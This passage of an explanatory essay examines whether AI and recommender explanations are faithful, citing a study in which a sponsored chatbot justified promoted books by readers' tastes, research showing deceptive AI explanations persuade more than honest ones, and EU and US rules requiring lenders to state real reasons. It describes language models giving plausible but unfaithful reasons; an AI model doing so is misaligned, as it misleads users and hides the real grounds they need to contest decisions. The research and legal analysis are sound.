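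Most people did not notice any bias. Only 22.3% of those who used the promotional chatbot without labels reported bias, but 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored. The labels and warning did not significantly reduce the share of people who chose a sponsored book.

Salvi and colleagues also analysed the reasons the chatbots gave, and found that the promotional chatbot linked sponsored books to the reader's tastes much more often than it did other books, a difference of 65 percentage points. Sponsorship was assigned at random, so sponsored books can't have suited readers better on average, and the sponsorship itself must have caused the difference. The researchers did not count how many individual reasons misreported their cause, but the study shows that chatbots regularly cited readers' tastes when promoting books they favoured for commercial reasons.

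Many of those reasons may still have been true. Claims that the catalogue clearly contradicted were only 3 points more common for sponsored books. The chatbot could correctly tell a fan of spy novels that a book suited their taste, without disclosing that it would have said less about the book if another had been sponsored.

Participants could also exchange their book for a dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between the groups, so the promotion didn't make people value their choices less. After participants learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in each group with a promotional chatbot. Some participants evidently cared about the sponsorship, although few had detected it.

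### An experiment that would settle the question

To test whether users can tell true explanations from invented ones, researchers would need to show people true and false reasons for their own recommendations, matched for length, detail and tone. The nearest precedent is *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), which used GPT-3 to write one honest and one deceptive explanation of whether each of 28 news headlines was true. The honest and deceptive texts did not differ significantly in word count, sentiment, reading level or subjectivity.

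People rated how true each headline seemed from 1 to 5, read the AI's verdict and explanation, and could then change their rating. Deceptive explanations changed ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. Honest explanations may have had less effect because many people had already rated the headlines correctly and had little reason to change. People were less likely to believe a false headline when the deceptive explanation didn't logically support the AI's verdict.

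The study also shows how carefully researchers need to check what is true. It included trivia questions as well as headlines, and in one published example, the true statement that an aeroplane's black box is bright orange is labelled deceptive.

For recommendations, researchers could use a system with known causes, like Ana's. Each user would see one reason, chosen at random.

| Explanation of *The Bourne Identity* | Has Ana watched the film it cites? | Would deleting that film change the recommendation? |
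|---|---|---|
| "Because you watched *Casino Royale*" | Yes | Yes |
| "Because you watched *Amélie*" | Yes | No |
| "Because you watched *Titanic*" | No | No |

These sentences differ only in the title, but *Casino Royale* is also the most obvious match for a spy thriller. People might choose it because it sounds right, without being able to detect the true cause. The researchers should therefore include recommendations for which the film that influenced the result looks less relevant than one that had no effect. They could also test longer explanations, with the same amount of detail about each film.

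Some participants would say whether they thought the reason was real. If half the reasons were real, people who guessed would be right 50% of the time. With about 800 people making one judgement each, the researchers would have a good chance of distinguishing a 55% success rate from guessing.

Others would rate the film after reading the explanation and again after watching it, as in Bilgic and Mooney's test. The researchers would then track these users' satisfaction with the service for several months, because people might gradually lose trust in reasons that prove false. A final group would try to get different recommendations by deleting the film named in the explanation. If the recommendations didn't change, that might be the user's first sign that the reason was false.

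If ratings and later satisfaction were lower for both kinds of false reason, companies could use these measures to detect false explanations. If they were lower only for the *Titanic* explanation, companies could use feedback to find mistakes about people's own histories, but would still have to test the recommender to find false causes. The second result seems more likely, because few of Salvi and colleagues' participants noticed a hidden sponsor.

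## What the law requires an explanation to say

Readers seldom notice a false reason, so it matters whether the law forbids one. The law mostly doesn't forbid false reasons for film recommendations. When a lender refuses a loan, both EU and US law require it to explain what actually happened, though the required details differ.

### A refused loan

Suppose a bank adds up points for four factors and refuses anyone with a total below 150. Ben gets 120.

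| Factor | Ben's points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Card balances | 10 | 60 |
| Income | 30 | 50 |
| Payment history | 50 | 60 |
| Length of credit history | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 120 | 220 |

The bank gives a language model Ben's application and the outcome, but not the points, and asks it to write to him. The letter reads, "We could not approve your loan because your income is low." Ben does earn less than most applicants, so the statement about his income is factual. The explanation is also plausible, because people know that lenders consider income. But it is unfaithful, because even with the maximum points for income, Ben would have had only 140. Card balances are the only factor that could have changed the decision by itself.

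Ben believes the letter and takes an evening job. Six months later his income earns him 40 points, his card balances are the same, and the bank refuses him again with 130 points. If he had put the extra earnings towards his card debt, he might have got the loan. The letter could also hide a mistake. If the bank's records included a stranger's credit card, Ben would have no reason to check them, because he would think his income was the problem.

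### The GDPR and the procedure "actually applied"

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's introduction gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A film recommendation would hardly ever qualify. Exceptions include decisions that a contract requires or that the person has explicitly agreed to. In those cases the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

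The Court of Justice of the EU interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case much like Ben's. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk in an automated assessment. The agency then gave CK information that showed her credit standing as very good, and told her it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". An Austrian court saw clear signs that this information was false.

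The Court of Justice ruled that CK could demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The word "actually" means the explanation must be faithful. If the real assessment differed from the one the agency described, the agency had to explain the difference. The Court reasoned that people can't properly contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. Ben's letter would fail this requirement because it would lead him to argue about his income instead of the real reason for the decision.

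The explanation must also be concise and intelligible. Sending the person a formula or describing every step isn't enough, and the company must explain its system even if it is complicated. For profiling like CK's, the Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person the extent to which a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation. Ben's might read, "We would have approved your loan if your card balances had been below 30% of your limits."

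The suggestion leaves some questions open. The Court also wants people to understand which of their data the system used, but a sentence about card balances doesn't mention the other three factors. The Court didn't discuss what to do when any of several changes would have changed the decision. For example, Ben could also have passed with 30 points for card balances and 40 for a longer credit history.

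CK also wanted to know whether she could check the explanation herself. The Austrian court's expert had proposed giving her the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule over about a year. The Court of Justice did not require all of this. If a company believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must show that information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. A false explanation breaks the law, but the person who receives it may need a regulator or court to help discover that it is false.

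These rights depend on the decision being automated. The Court had already held in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment that a credit agency's score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A bank therefore can't always avoid the rules by having an employee approve decisions based on the score.

The European Commission has proposed amending Article 22. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the digital rights network EDRi welcomed a draft from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, because it appeared to drop that change. The Council's *Presidency revised compromise text on the Digital Omnibus* (2026) was still a draft for discussion in late May.

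### A right in the AI Act that may not work yet

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* also covers decisions that a person makes using an AI system's output. It applies to most high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III. Leaseurope, a leasing trade association, notes that systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. Someone who believes that a decision covered by the article has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the "main elements of the decision".

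Article 86's wording is less exact than the Court's. Suppose a loan officer refuses Ben after seeing his score of 120. The bank could tell Ben that the officer relied on a low score, and argue that this explains the system's role and the main element of the decision. Ben could reply that an explanation isn't meaningful if it doesn't help him understand the score. The Court's reading of "meaningful" in the GDPR supports him, but Article 86 doesn't settle the point.

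It is also unclear whether Ben can use this right yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm A&O Shearman, explains that the parts of the Act that lawmakers had not postponed began to apply on 2 August 2026. Article 86 seems to be one of them, since the amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), doesn't postpone it. But the regulation does postpone the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, until 2 December 2027. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, so the bank could argue that no system falls under it until then.

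If a high-risk system is already in use when the postponed rules start, the Act applies to the companies that supply or use it only if its design later changes significantly. This strengthens the bank's case, because a bank that keeps its old scoring system might never owe Ben an explanation under Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

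### General descriptions of recommenders

Ana has much weaker rights than Ben. Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to describe the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, along with any options for changing them. The description must cover the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. The Act's definition of a platform covers services that distribute material from their users, such as YouTube or Facebook. A service that streams only its own catalogue of films would normally fall outside it.

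Even if Article 27 covered Ana's service, the service could comply by stating that it recommends films watched by people with similar viewing histories. It wouldn't have to tell her that it ranked *The Bourne Identity* first because of *Casino Royale*. The general description must be accurate, so this service couldn't name genre as its main criterion. But Article 27 sets no standard for a reason the service chooses to show beside a film. General consumer law might forbid a false reason if it led someone to buy something.

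The Act requires more for advertisements. Under Article 26, a platform must let users find out, directly from the ad, the main parameters that determined who would see it.

### Facebook's explanations of its ads

Facebook offered explanations of individual ads before this law existed, and researchers tested them. In *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (2018), Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues collected ads and their explanations from volunteers through a browser extension. They also bought ads aimed at volunteers, so they could compare the explanations of those ads with the targeting criteria they had chosen.

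The explanations were often incomplete. When an ad used several criteria, Facebook revealed at most one besides basic details such as age and location. It seemed to favour the criterion that applied to the most people. If an advertiser targeted people interested in both music and a rare illness, the explanation would probably mention only music, although the illness would tell users far more about why they in particular saw the ad. An advertiser could exploit this by adding a common interest to hide a sensitive one.

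Some explanations were also misleading because they suggested that the advertiser might have chosen criteria it had not used. For example, an explanation could mention the user's age range and location when the advertiser had not specified them. The word "may" kept such an explanation from being strictly false, but a user could still wrongly conclude that the advertiser had chosen those criteria.

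These results describe Facebook as it was then, and the company has since changed its ad explanations. The method is still useful, because anyone who can buy an ad can set its targeting criteria and check whether the explanation includes them. Auditors can't do the same for ordinary posts, because outsiders don't set the criteria a feed uses to select them.

### Specific reasons under US credit law

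The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people to reasons when a lender refuses them credit, whether a person or a program made the decision. Regulation B contains the detailed rules, and a federal agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), is responsible for most of them. The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* requires the reasons to be specific and to include the principal ones, so a lender can't just tell an applicant that they failed to reach the qualifying score.

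The CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, comes close to defining faithfulness. It requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. This holds even if the applicant can't see what a factor, such as the age of a car, has to do with creditworthiness. A lender therefore can't replace a strange reason with a more plausible one. Ben's letter breaks these rules because it leaves out his card balances.

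A lender that uses a scoring system may choose the principal reasons by comparing the applicant's points for each factor with the average for either people who only just passed or all applicants. The table shows both comparisons for Ben, using invented averages.

| Factor | Ben | Average, just passed | Ben's shortfall | Average, all applicants | Ben's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card balances | 10 | 45 | 35 | 50 | 40 |
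| Income | 30 | 30 | 0 | 42 | 12 |
| Payment history | 50 | 48 | None | 50 | 0 |
| Length of credit history | 30 | 29 | None | 38 | 8 |

Card balances come first in both comparisons. Income is a reason only in the comparison with all applicants, so one bank could list it second while another with the same scores would leave it out. SHAP values also depend on the choice of baseline. The interpretation allows any other method that produces substantially similar results, but both of its example methods require separate points for each factor, which a neural network doesn't have. SHAP could calculate a contribution for each input, but the interpretation doesn't settle whether its results would be similar enough.

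Regulation B also covers decisions made in stages. If Ben fails an automated check, the reasons must come from that check. If he passes it and an employee then refuses him, the reasons must come from the employee's review. No EU or US rule described here requires a similar stage-by-stage account of a film recommendation.

Regulation B demands less than the GDPR in that the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A letter that gave "card balances" as the reason would probably comply, although Ben wouldn't learn how much he had to reduce them.

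### The withdrawn circulars

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022) applied these rules to models so opaque that lenders themselves can't identify the reasons for a refusal. Lenders still had to give precise reasons, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Circular 2022-03* (2022) explains. The CFPB also warned that methods for explaining a model afterwards only approximate it, and that lenders must be able to check the approximation. In Circular 2023-03, it told lenders not to rely on the checklist in its sample forms if the reasons listed there did not accurately reflect the principal reasons for a refusal.

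The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), a US advocacy group, counts 67 documents withdrawn that day. NCLC (2025) points out that the agency did not criticise any of them individually. The agency gave general reasons, including a wish to reduce the burden on companies and plans to reduce its own enforcement.

The withdrawal did not change Regulation B or its official interpretation. The notes to the sample forms still make much the same point as the second circular. Under a parallel version of the regulation that CustomsMobile last checked in August 2026, a lender can't comply just by ticking a listed reason if the factors on the form are not the ones it used. The CFPB amended Regulation B in 2026, but the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) concern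 discrimination, discouraging applicants and special credit programmes. Lenders must therefore still give accurate reasons. The agency is less likely to pursue those who don't, but applicants can also sue.

### Which approaches would comply

The table applies the rules on individual decisions to the five approaches, using Ben's loan as the example. The entries for Article 86 assume it applies to the bank.

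| Basis of the explanation | GDPR, Article 15 | AI Act, Article 86 | Regulation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the reader would find useful | Not enough | Probably not enough | Not enough |
| True facts about the applicant | Not enough | Probably not enough | Not enough |
| An analysis of the trained model, put into words | Enough if accurate and clear | Probably enough | Enough if it gives every principal reason |
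| A model that people can read directly | Enough if the wording is accurate and clear | Probably enough | Enough if it gives every principal reason |
| The deciding language model's own account | Enough only if accurate | Unclear | Enough only if accurate and no principal reason is missing |

A helpful justification is therefore not enough when a lender owes someone reasons. Checking its facts doesn't solve the problem, because Ben's income really is low. The lender could still add a justification to the required reasons, for example as advice on managing debt.

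A readable model makes compliance easiest. Ben's bank can take the reasons from the points and put them into a fixed template. An analysis of an opaque model could also work, and a counterfactual explanation fits the Court's suggestion well. But a method that estimates the smallest change needed to alter the outcome can be wrong, as ACCENT often was. Before sending the letter, the bank should change the applicant's data as the letter describes and rerun the model. It should also check the wording against the applicant's file.

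Self-explanations are riskier because, as Pawar and colleagues found, they often leave out strong influences. Not every omitted influence would legally count as a principal reason, but a lender that sent out self-explanations unchecked would probably break Regulation B in some cases.

Article 27 of the Digital Services Act, by contrast, requires a description of the whole recommender, so even a faithful explanation of why one film was recommended would not satisfy it. Self-explanations might be more useful here, because a large collection of them is a better guide to a model than any single one. A platform could draft its description from such a collection and then test it against the recommender.

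None of these rules sets an acceptable error rate for an explanation method. A method that is right 95% of the time would still give a false reason to 50 of every 1,000 refused applicants, each of whom is entitled to a true one. A likely guess doesn't meet that duty, so a lender that can't find out why its model refuses people would have to use a model it can explain, or have someone review each application and give the reasons for the reviewer's own decision.
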